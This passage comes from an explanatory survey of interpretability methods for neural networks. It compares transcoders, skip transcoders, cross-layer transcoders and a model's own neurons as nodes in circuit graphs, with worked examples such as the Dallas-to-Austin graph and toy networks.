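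With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. The three most variable features responded to certain ranges of years and promoted the years that followed. The 24th feature raised all years about equally, and adding it caused a sharp drop in the score. Leaving it out avoided the drop, but that choice was made after seeing the result. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP. The neurons were also picked by variance, which is a crude method because a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer.

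### SAEs and transcoders in one graph

In GPT-2 small, Ge and colleagues used SAEs to extract features from token embeddings and attention outputs, and replaced the MLPs with transcoders. With the attention weights fixed, every edge in the resulting graph is linear.

They also introduced a different way to prune such a graph. The usual method runs one full backward pass and then discards nodes with low scores, so a node can score highly because of a path through other nodes that the final circuit leaves out. Their hierarchical attribution stops the gradient at a weak node as soon as the backward pass reaches it. On 20 prompts from the indirect object task, this recovered more of the logit than the usual method at the same number of nodes. However, they had removed all error nodes beforehand, so the circuits omit their contribution.

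One small circuit detects whether a token is inside square brackets. In the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for opening brackets supplied about 103 per cent of the detector's activation at the "2" and 314 per cent at the "3". The figures exceed 100 because other inputs are negative. At the "3", a feature for closing brackets subtracts from the total because the inner bracket has closed. On average, 84 per cent of the opening-bracket feature's contribution passed through a single attention head.

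### Skip transcoders

Later comparisons disagreed about reconstruction. Shi and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope paper, which introduced a public collection of dictionaries, found that transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs strictly less well than SAEs at six layers of Gemma 2 2B. One possible reason is that a transcoder with 32 active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, whereas a real MLP can respond along many more.

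Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path around the sparse features:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

They trained this skip transcoder on four models with up to about 2 billion parameters. The table gives their results with 32 active features for the smallest and largest models. Detection and simulation are the automated interpretability tests described earlier.

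| Model and dictionary | Detection accuracy | Simulation correlation | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, SAE | 70.2% | 0.28 | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M, transcoder | 78.7% | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M, skip transcoder | 80.9% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 75.8% | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B, skip transcoder | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder was more interpretable than the SAE but damaged the model slightly more. The skip path removed that disadvantage. Paulo and colleagues concluded that researchers should prefer transcoders to SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Part of the gap in interpretability may come from where the encoder reads, though, because their SAEs read the MLP's output while the transcoders read its input. When Dunefsky and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders that both read the input, the interpretability ratings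 were almost equal. Transcoders showed no clear advantage in sparse probing or feature absorption, and Paulo and colleagues ran no circuit experiments.

In a graph, the skip path preserves the fixed part of an edge. If one skip transcoder lies between source and target, the fixed part becomes $r_t^{\top}(I + W_{\text{skip}})\,w_s$, leaving normalisation aside. In the earlier example, if $W_{\text{skip}}$ maps $(0.5, 1)$ to $(0, 0.5)$, the fixed part rises from 2 to 2.5. However, the part of the MLP's computation that the skip path carries no longer has a node. Plain transcoders are still used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in Qwen3 models with ReLU transcoders of 163,840 features each.

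### Circuits in an image model

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied transcoders to FLUX.1 schnell, a model that turns noise into an image in four steps. The model's early blocks have separate MLPs for text and image positions. They compared transcoders with SAEs at three depths for both kinds of position, training three transcoders and three SAEs in each of the six configurations. The transcoders and SAEs had identical architectures and differed only in their training objective. At matched L0, the transcoders' reconstruction error was about the same as the SAEs' or slightly lower in all six configurations.

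They then built graphs for individual features. When someone asks for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one. The graph for an image feature for red had positive edges from text features that associate the words "stop sign" with red, and negative edges from features for the requested colour. Over eight such prompts with 30 images each, the model produced the requested colour 36 per cent of the time. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56 per cent, and also suppressing three text features from its graph raised it to 82 per cent.

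Choosing the three extra features by how often they fired together with the red feature, which needs no graph, gave 77 per cent, not significantly different from the result with the graph's features. But the graph's features ruined the object in 14 per cent of images, compared with 22 per cent for the other choice, so the main benefit was a more selective edit. The graphs are also far from complete. For image features, other features supplied only 46 per cent of the target's input after pruning, and error nodes supplied 30 per cent. For text features, other features supplied 84 per cent.

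### The same outputs by another route

A transcoder can match the MLP's outputs by a different mechanism, a risk that does not arise for an SAE, which only has to describe what an activation contains. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, gives an example. Its toy MLP takes the absolute value of each input separately, using the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons. But if one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, makes up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder learns a feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$. The sparsity penalty favours this because it needs one active feature instead of three.

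Suppose the special feature has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and no other feature is active near $p$. The transcoder's output is correct at $p$. If the first input drops to 0.8, the transcoder returns 0.8 in all three places, but the correct output is 0.8, 1 and 1. A graph for $p$ would show one memorised pattern even though the model performs three independent calculations.

Olah's first reply is that each transcoder has to match the real MLP's output after a single nonlinear step, which leaves little room to compute that output differently. Small differences can still add up over layers. Dunefsky and colleagues found a GPT-2 feature that activated at 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so much of the distinction was lost.

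A second remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. In the example, the true Jacobian at $p$ is diagonal, but the special feature makes each output depend on all three inputs. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians removed the feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition probably adds small terms to the Jacobian that a good transcoder should ignore. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses the same quantity to test existing transcoders against real MLPs.

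In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) also provide evidence from a language model whose true units are known. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, and then trained a transcoder and an SAE of the same width and sparsity on one layer. The true write vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with their nearest counterparts in the transcoder and 0.465 with those in the SAE. The transcoder still had the higher similarity when they changed the number of active features or the activation function.

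The result favours transcoders over SAEs, but it also shows how much transcoders can miss. This MLP has exactly the form of a TopK transcoder, so a perfect solution existed, but training did not find it. Ordinary MLPs have many more neurons active at once and have no such perfect solution.

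## Should one feature write to several layers?

A per-layer transcoder describes each MLP separately. If ten consecutive MLPs strengthen the same concept, the graph may need a chain of ten nodes where one would explain as much. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use a single node, because each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes graphs shorter, but a feature that writes to much later layers can also leave out intermediate steps that the model computes.

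### Why one concept turns up in many layers

*Circuit Tracing* links much of the repetition to normalisation. In many models the residual stream grows roughly exponentially across layers, and the normalisation step before each block divides the stream by a measure of its size. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10. If the stream grows to length 40, the concept's relative size falls from a tenth to a fortieth, so later MLPs have to amplify it to keep it readable.

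Several layers may also compute one feature together. A later MLP can read both the original input and what the earlier MLP added, so two neighbouring MLPs can behave almost like two halves of a wider one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) calls this cross-layer superposition. In its hypothetical example, two features persist through several layers and combine into a third. SAEs on the residual stream would need 13 nodes to describe this, although there are only three concepts.

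### From crosscoders to CLTs

A crosscoder is a dictionary whose features describe several layers at once. In its basic form, it reads the activations $h_\ell$ of all the layers and rebuilds all of them from one sparse code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers. Its sparsity penalty multiplies each activation by the summed lengths of that feature's write vectors.

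Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder, trained across all the layers of an 18-layer model, with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. The crosscoder described the whole model with far fewer active features at the same error, but at large compute budgets it needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their write vectors also changed direction from layer to layer, so an analyst could not reliably find the same concept in two layers by looking for the same direction.

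A basic crosscoder feature makes a poor node because its activation can depend on later layers, so influence in the graph could run backwards. A CLT feature reads only one layer, and it predicts MLP outputs, as a transcoder does. If $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP, then

$$z_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z_k .$$

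All layers train together on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat y_\ell - y_\ell\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\,i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert w_{\ell,i}\rVert_2\, z_{\ell,i}\big),$$

where $w_{\ell,i}$ is the list of all of a feature's write vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and flattens out at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

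### What a CLT costs

With $L$ layers, $N$ features per layer and a residual stream of width $d$, a set of per-layer transcoders has $LNd$ encoder weights and $LNd$ decoder weights. A CLT has the same number of encoder weights but $\tfrac12L(L+1)Nd$ decoder weights, because a feature in the first layer needs $L$ write vectors, one in the second needs $L-1$, and so on.

Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. By these formulas, the CLT has about 20 billion weights, compared with about 4 billion for per-layer transcoders of the same size and a little over 1 billion for the model itself. Training used 300 million tokens and took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Storing the model's activations would have taken about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced this to about 4. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama reached replacement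 scores of about 0.8.

Researchers can now use existing CLTs for some small models instead of training their own. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, CLT support in *circuit-tracer*, and a training library from the research group EleutherAI. But in 2026, Draye and colleagues still said that published applications of CLTs were limited and that training them took a lot of compute. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 H100 hours.

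### Comparisons with per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features on an 18-layer research model. The largest averaged 88 active features per token, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. When they replaced every MLP with this CLT, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in half of the test cases.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability. Both did much better than the model's own neurons with every activation below a threshold set to zero. This thresholding is a harsh test for neurons because it removes the combined effect of many weak activations.

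The CLT's clearest gain was shorter paths. Path length here is the average number of edges between the input tokens and the logit, weighted by each path's influence. In the earlier example with features $p$ and $q$, two-edge paths carry 87.5 per cent of the token's influence and a three-edge path carries the rest, so the average is 2.125. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1.

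Shorter paths also leave fewer places for an error node to interrupt the explanation. Of the two graphs described earlier, the one with a replacement score of 0.61 came from a CLT and the one with 0.37 came from per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* reports that CLTs kept some of their advantage at equal training compute, doing better on some measures and about as well on others.

The intervention checks favour CLTs much less. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed a feature and compared each replacement model's response with the original model's. The directions of the responses agreed about equally well for both kinds of transcoder. The per-layer version had the smaller error one layer after the perturbation, although its errors then grew slightly faster. The shorter CLT graphs are easier to read, but they are not clearly closer to the model's own mechanism.

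Stepan Shabalin and four co-authors independently found similar results when they compared architectures on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B in the joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others. CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, even with equal numbers of parameters, but the per-layer versions were "not dramatically worse". Skip transcoders, a possible substitute that needs less compute, reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs better than plain transcoders but didn't improve the replacement score. Shabalin's team suspects that the skip path passes on errors from earlier layers. The team also got better small graphs by training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as they finally wanted and then pruning.

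*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that cross-layer and per-layer transcoders behaved very similarly in an image classifier. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late MLPs, and both got worse when they replaced every MLP at all positions.

### The Dallas graph

The graph for the Dallas prompt came from a CLT with 30 million features, trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues grouped the graph's main features by hand. One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Another runs from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". A third runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

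Testing such a graph requires care because a CLT feature writes to many places. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and the real MLP at layer 3 responds to what layer 2 wrote. An experimenter who adds both write vectors while the model runs will count the effect at layer 3 twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate the changed MLP outputs in advance, hold them fixed up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally after that.

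Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups and labels before testing them. They then pushed each group to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

| Change | Effect inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, while "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, while "Texas" hardly changes | – |
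| Suppress "say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes worked too, but needed stronger activations. Lin found similar effects in Gemma 2 2B, where suppressing "Texas" gave "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature gave "Sacramento".

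These results are good evidence that a Texas step exists and affects the answer. They are weaker evidence for the shortcut, since the CLT could have skipped a step between the "Dallas" features and "say Austin", making the effect look direct. The example was also chosen from the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

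### Does the training reward skipped steps?

Lindsey and colleagues warned in the crosscoder study that a causal account built from cross-layer features would probably differ from the model's actual mechanism. The Copenhagen graph is a likely example. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers, but the CLT version shows none of this interaction.

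The sparsity penalty can encourage such omissions. Suppose one MLP computes an intermediate result and the next MLP uses it to compute the answer. Two features, one per layer, could represent the two steps. If each has an activation of 1 and a write vector of length 1, and $c = 1$, the penalty is $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$. A single early feature that writes both results has a joined write vector of length $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of $\tanh(\sqrt2) = 0.89$. If both versions reconstruct the outputs equally well, training favours the single feature.

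Researchers showed this in a small network whose weights they had set by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are each 1 or −1, and it has to detect whether $x_1$ differs from $x_2$ and $x_3$ also differs from $x_4$. The first MLP tests the two pairs separately:

$$\begin{aligned} n_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1), & n_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - 1),\\ n_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4 - 1), & n_4 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3 - 1). \end{aligned}$$

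The second MLP combines the results:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 - 1).$$

On the input $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, the first MLP gives $n_1 = n_3 = 1$, and the second gives $m = 1$. One early feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 - 3)$, equals 1 on this input and 0 on the other fifteen, so it can write the correct values of $n_1$ and $n_3$ to the first MLP's output and the correct value of $m$ to the second's.

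The trained CLT learned such a solution. It reconstructed both MLPs perfectly on all 16 inputs using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both MLPs perfectly, but they kept a second-layer feature that reads $n_1$ to $n_4$. An intervention distinguishes the two accounts. Blocking $n_1$ to $n_4$ from reaching the second MLP makes $m$ drop to zero in the real network, but the CLT graph implies that $m$ would not change.

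A single layer can compute the function, so the CLT's account is valid as a description of the network's outputs, but people draw circuit graphs to learn how the network reaches them. Even if a wrong mechanism matters only when it makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, the feature above makes such a prediction. On $(3, -1, 1, 1)$, the real network gives $m = 2$, but the feature gives 1.

It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer had over three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In CLT graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contributions to the top logit came from features in the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs they came from layers throughout the model. Both findings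 fit the objection, but they also fit the intended use of a CLT, which is to represent a persistent concept once, at the layer where it first appears.

In the text of the MIT software licence, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contains late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features fired on 11 of 20 newly written lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The CLT graph has no such features, and it looks as if the model has only memorised the text. The per-layer features do seem to represent something the model uses in general. But the CLT may have missed them for another reason, such as limited training, so this example does not show that the penalty was responsible.

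The Dallas graph shows that CLTs do not always skip steps, probably because skipping requires more features when many inputs share an intermediate result. Without a Texas feature, a CLT might need separate features for every combination of a Texan city and a question about the state. An intermediate feature would not reduce the number of features needed for a memorised passage, so there is more reason to suspect skipped steps in graphs of memorised text.

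One proposed fix is to penalise the sum of the write vectors' lengths, as crosscoders do, instead of the length of their concatenation. If the penalty were proportional to length, the single feature in the example would be penalised as much as the two separate ones together. But the CLT loss uses tanh, which flattens as length grows, so the single feature's penalty rises only from 0.89 to 0.96, still well below the 1.52 for the two separate features. This may explain why a researcher who tried the change on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers.

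Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers and a limit of five, this would also cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390. However, it would lose some accuracy. When Lindsey and colleagues limited crosscoders to windows of layers, performance changed steadily with window width, and no width gave an especially good trade-off. Steps could also still be skipped inside each window.

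### A test on a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studies prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier researchers had found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the given one and suppress years before it. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, 79 of them active on average. When the CLT replaced the MLPs, the model reached 59 per cent token accuracy. The team then drew a graph for the 1711 prompt and measured how its most influential features behaved when the starting year changed.

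Many of the features were relevant and interpretable. Several fired just before the larger numbers in a text and promoted later years. One promoted even numbers after odd ones and also fired on the "and" in "pros and cons", which suggests that it represents opposites in general.

The features nevertheless looked less tidy than the neurons. One of the strongest mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Narrow features like these resemble entries in a lookup table. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the earlier study chose its neurons using many prompts. Goodfire suggests that combining scores over several prompts might reveal a cleaner circuit.

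The joint review describes a related problem in explaining how language models add numbers. Other research found that the models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Sparse transcoders can preserve the information in a structure like this while breaking up its geometry.

### Weights that hold across prompts

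A general algorithm should be visible in connections that stay the same from prompt to prompt. For two CLT features, the fixed part of an edge is the target's read vector multiplied by everything the source writes before the target's layer:

$$V_{st} = r_t^{\top} \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} w_s^{\ell}.$$

Researchers call this a virtual weight, because it is a product of dictionary vectors instead of a single stored parameter.

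Virtual weights can be informative within a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of those sums. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed features for sums ending in 5.

Interference between overlapping vectors makes the weights between features hard to interpret across all text. In the 18-layer model, a significant share of even the largest one in a million positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

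Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to examine weight by weight. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in all, and scored them in two ways.

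A weight's effectiveness measures how much it changes the model's predictions. If $q$ is the vector of changes that the weight makes to the logits, and $p$ the model's next-token probabilities, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(q)\big].$$

If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.3, its effectiveness on that input is $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. If the token's probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is only about 0.0002, because the token remains very unlikely. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss from removing it, so a weight with negative helpfulness makes the model worse.

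The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is only slightly harmful, since its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the token's most effective weights. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place.

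The largest weights were sometimes helpful, as they were for a feature that responds to Chinese text. Overall, though, effectiveness distinguished helpful weights from harmful ones better than size did. In every family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by about 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, far more than the original model has. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. An estimated 2.4 per cent of the weights supplied 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but even that would be about 8 million weights. Turner and colleagues conclude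 that better filtering will not be enough to make the model readable, and that researchers need a better set of units.

Sparsely connected CLTs are meant to learn such units directly. During training, a learned mask sets most virtual weights to zero, so each feature depends on the same few earlier features for every prompt. A first version for Pythia-70M combined CLTs with SAEs on the attention outputs and took its attention patterns from the original model. With a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable, but reconstruction was poor and many features never activated. Ordinary dictionaries trained the same way had similar problems, so the mask was probably not the main cause.

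Feature splitting is also a problem for the method. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that depends on animals in general needs a connection to each. The mask removes interference but does not prevent skipped steps. The early feature in the toy network needs only four inputs, so a limit on connections would do little to make training restore the missing second step.

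## Are a model's own neurons good enough as nodes?

A learned dictionary takes compute to train and leaves part of each activation unexplained. An MLP's hidden neurons have neither drawback, and in 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on them too early. On a narrow grammar task, a circuit of about 200 neurons now performs roughly as well as one made of SAE features. Neuron circuits are still hard to interpret, because one step of a computation can involve many neurons and a neuron's label may not explain its role on a given prompt.

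### Before or after the down projection

An analyst can measure an MLP's hidden activations, which come before the down projection, or its output, which comes after. The output has no preferred axes, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match would not change the function the model computes.

Rotating the hidden activations would change the function the model computes. For example, if two ReLU neurons receive the inputs $(1, -1)$, their activations are $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees before applying ReLU gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis.

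The size of a circuit depends on where its nodes are measured. For example, if one neuron writes along $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, a circuit of hidden neurons can represent its effect with one node, but a circuit of output coordinates needs four.

The hidden neurons' contributions also add up exactly to the MLP's output, so the MLP needs no error node. But the edges are still approximate, and attention blocks need separate treatment.

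Unlike a transcoder feature, a neuron in a gated MLP has a fixed write vector but no fixed read vector. Let $g$ and $u$ be its rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $c$ the logistic factor that RelP freezes. With RelP's half rule, the read vector is

$$r(x) = \tfrac{c}{2}\big[(u^{\top}x)\,g + (g^{\top}x)\,u\big].$$

Suppose $g = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$. On the input $(2, 1)$, the read vector is $(0.44, 0.88)$ and the activation is 1.76. On $(2, -1)$, the read vector is $(-0.44, 0.88)$ and the activation is −1.76. An earlier node that writes along $(1, 0)$ therefore pushes the activation up on the first input and down on the second, so an analyst can't read such an edge from the weights alone.

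A neuron's activation can also be negative, as in this example, and the neuron then writes in the direction opposite to its write vector. Researchers often label the two signs, or poles, separately.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared possible circuit nodes, including neurons and SAE features, in Llama 3.1 8B on the four subject-verb agreement tasks. For each task, they kept the highest-scoring nodes as the circuit. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, in the version with eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

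They first scored the nodes with integrated gradients. At similar faithfulness and completeness, switching from MLP outputs to hidden neurons gave the hundredfold reduction in circuit size mentioned earlier, but circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller.

Switching to RelP closed most of the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream, so the neurons' earlier disadvantage came partly from the attribution method. Hidden neurons also do far better than one would expect from the 1,500 "neurons" in the comparison by Marks and colleagues.

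Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden neurons make small circuits because their scores vary more and include more extreme values, so the top few account for more of the total effect. The highest-scoring hidden neurons were also spread fairly evenly across layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

The advantage of hidden neurons over MLP outputs does not depend on paired prompts. When the scoring used only the original sentences and compared each activation with zero, circuits built from hidden neurons were still considerably smaller than those built from the alternatives. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, hidden neurons again did far better than MLP outputs and came close to SAE features. Widening the SAEs from 16,000 to 65,000 features in the 2B model changed circuit size little.

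A small circuit can still be hard to read. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues inspected a circuit of 500 neurons. Neurons in the middle layers mostly represented the number of the subject, and neurons in the last layers represented the number of the upcoming verb. But the highest-scoring neuron at the subject, in layer 19, has poor automatic labels. The label for its positive pole mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), and the one for its negative pole mentions direct references to objects or concepts. The researchers had to read examples to find that the negative pole responds to plural subjects in English.

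The edges are much less sparse than the nodes. Arora and colleagues describe the roughly 100,000 edges that RelP needed on this task as 10 per cent of the candidates. But the 1,000 neurons they started from form at most 499,500 pairs, so 100,000 edges would be at least 20 per cent, or about 100 incoming edges per neuron. If the 10 per cent figure is right, there should be no more than about 50,000 edges, which is still too many to read one by one.

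The test is also a weak check on individual edges. A neuron is excluded from the circuit when it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and the evaluation, as described, then sets it to its average activation. The score therefore shows whether the edge weights select useful neurons, but a wrong edge between two useful neurons would not lower it.

### The Dallas graph in neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the steps of the Dallas graph in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions about state capitals. They traced the sum of the five highest logits back to the neurons, kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of that sum, and excluded 12 neurons by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

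From these they chose 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Capitals in English, capitals in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | States in English, states in several languages, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
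| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that involve capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | In one case, words ending in "un" |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found with the CLT. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers already knew those categories when they chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons by their descriptions. The other 234 neurons also met the threshold and may be involved in steps that the six groups leave out.

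The interventions give better evidence. For each group of neurons, Arora and colleagues chose a single factor between −4 and 4 and multiplied all the group's activations by it. This changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, produced the capitals of other states. The "state" group may matter only in combination with other neurons, or its label may be wrong.

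The strongest "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, also had a consistent effect across questions. Its description mentions the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Scaling this neuron alone between zero and twice its normal activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. For Dallas, the answer would change from "Austin" to "Texas". This supports the idea that the model takes a separate step from the state to its capital, and the evidence does not depend on a single chosen prompt.

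The comparison with CLTs is only qualitative. The two studies used different models and reported no common score, so they do not show whether neurons or CLT features describe a model more accurately. A direct test would trace the same prompts in one model with both kinds of node and compare the predicted effects of interventions.

### What counts as one job

Two studies from November 2026 examined what neurons do across ordinary text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

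They defined a neuron by its scalar activation and described its role through its connections. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. In an attribution graph, the neuron's incoming edges could help an analyst tell which mode is active.

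AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The controls were random texts, so overly broad descriptions could still score well.

The simulation test is stricter. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, measured the damage to the model, and then put back activations that a judge had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. This recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. The result applies only to strong activations, since most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A graph may include a neuron because its moderate activation matters on one prompt, and the test does not show that the description fits the neuron there.

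The original sparsity test also left each layer's shared expert untouched. This expert runs on every token, alongside the experts that the router chooses. When *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included the shared expert's neurons, the share of active neurons kept under the original rule rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. Ranking the shared and routed neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12 per cent.

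The same post reports tests on 23 open models with the rise in loss fixed at 2.9 per cent. Within each family of ordinary models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

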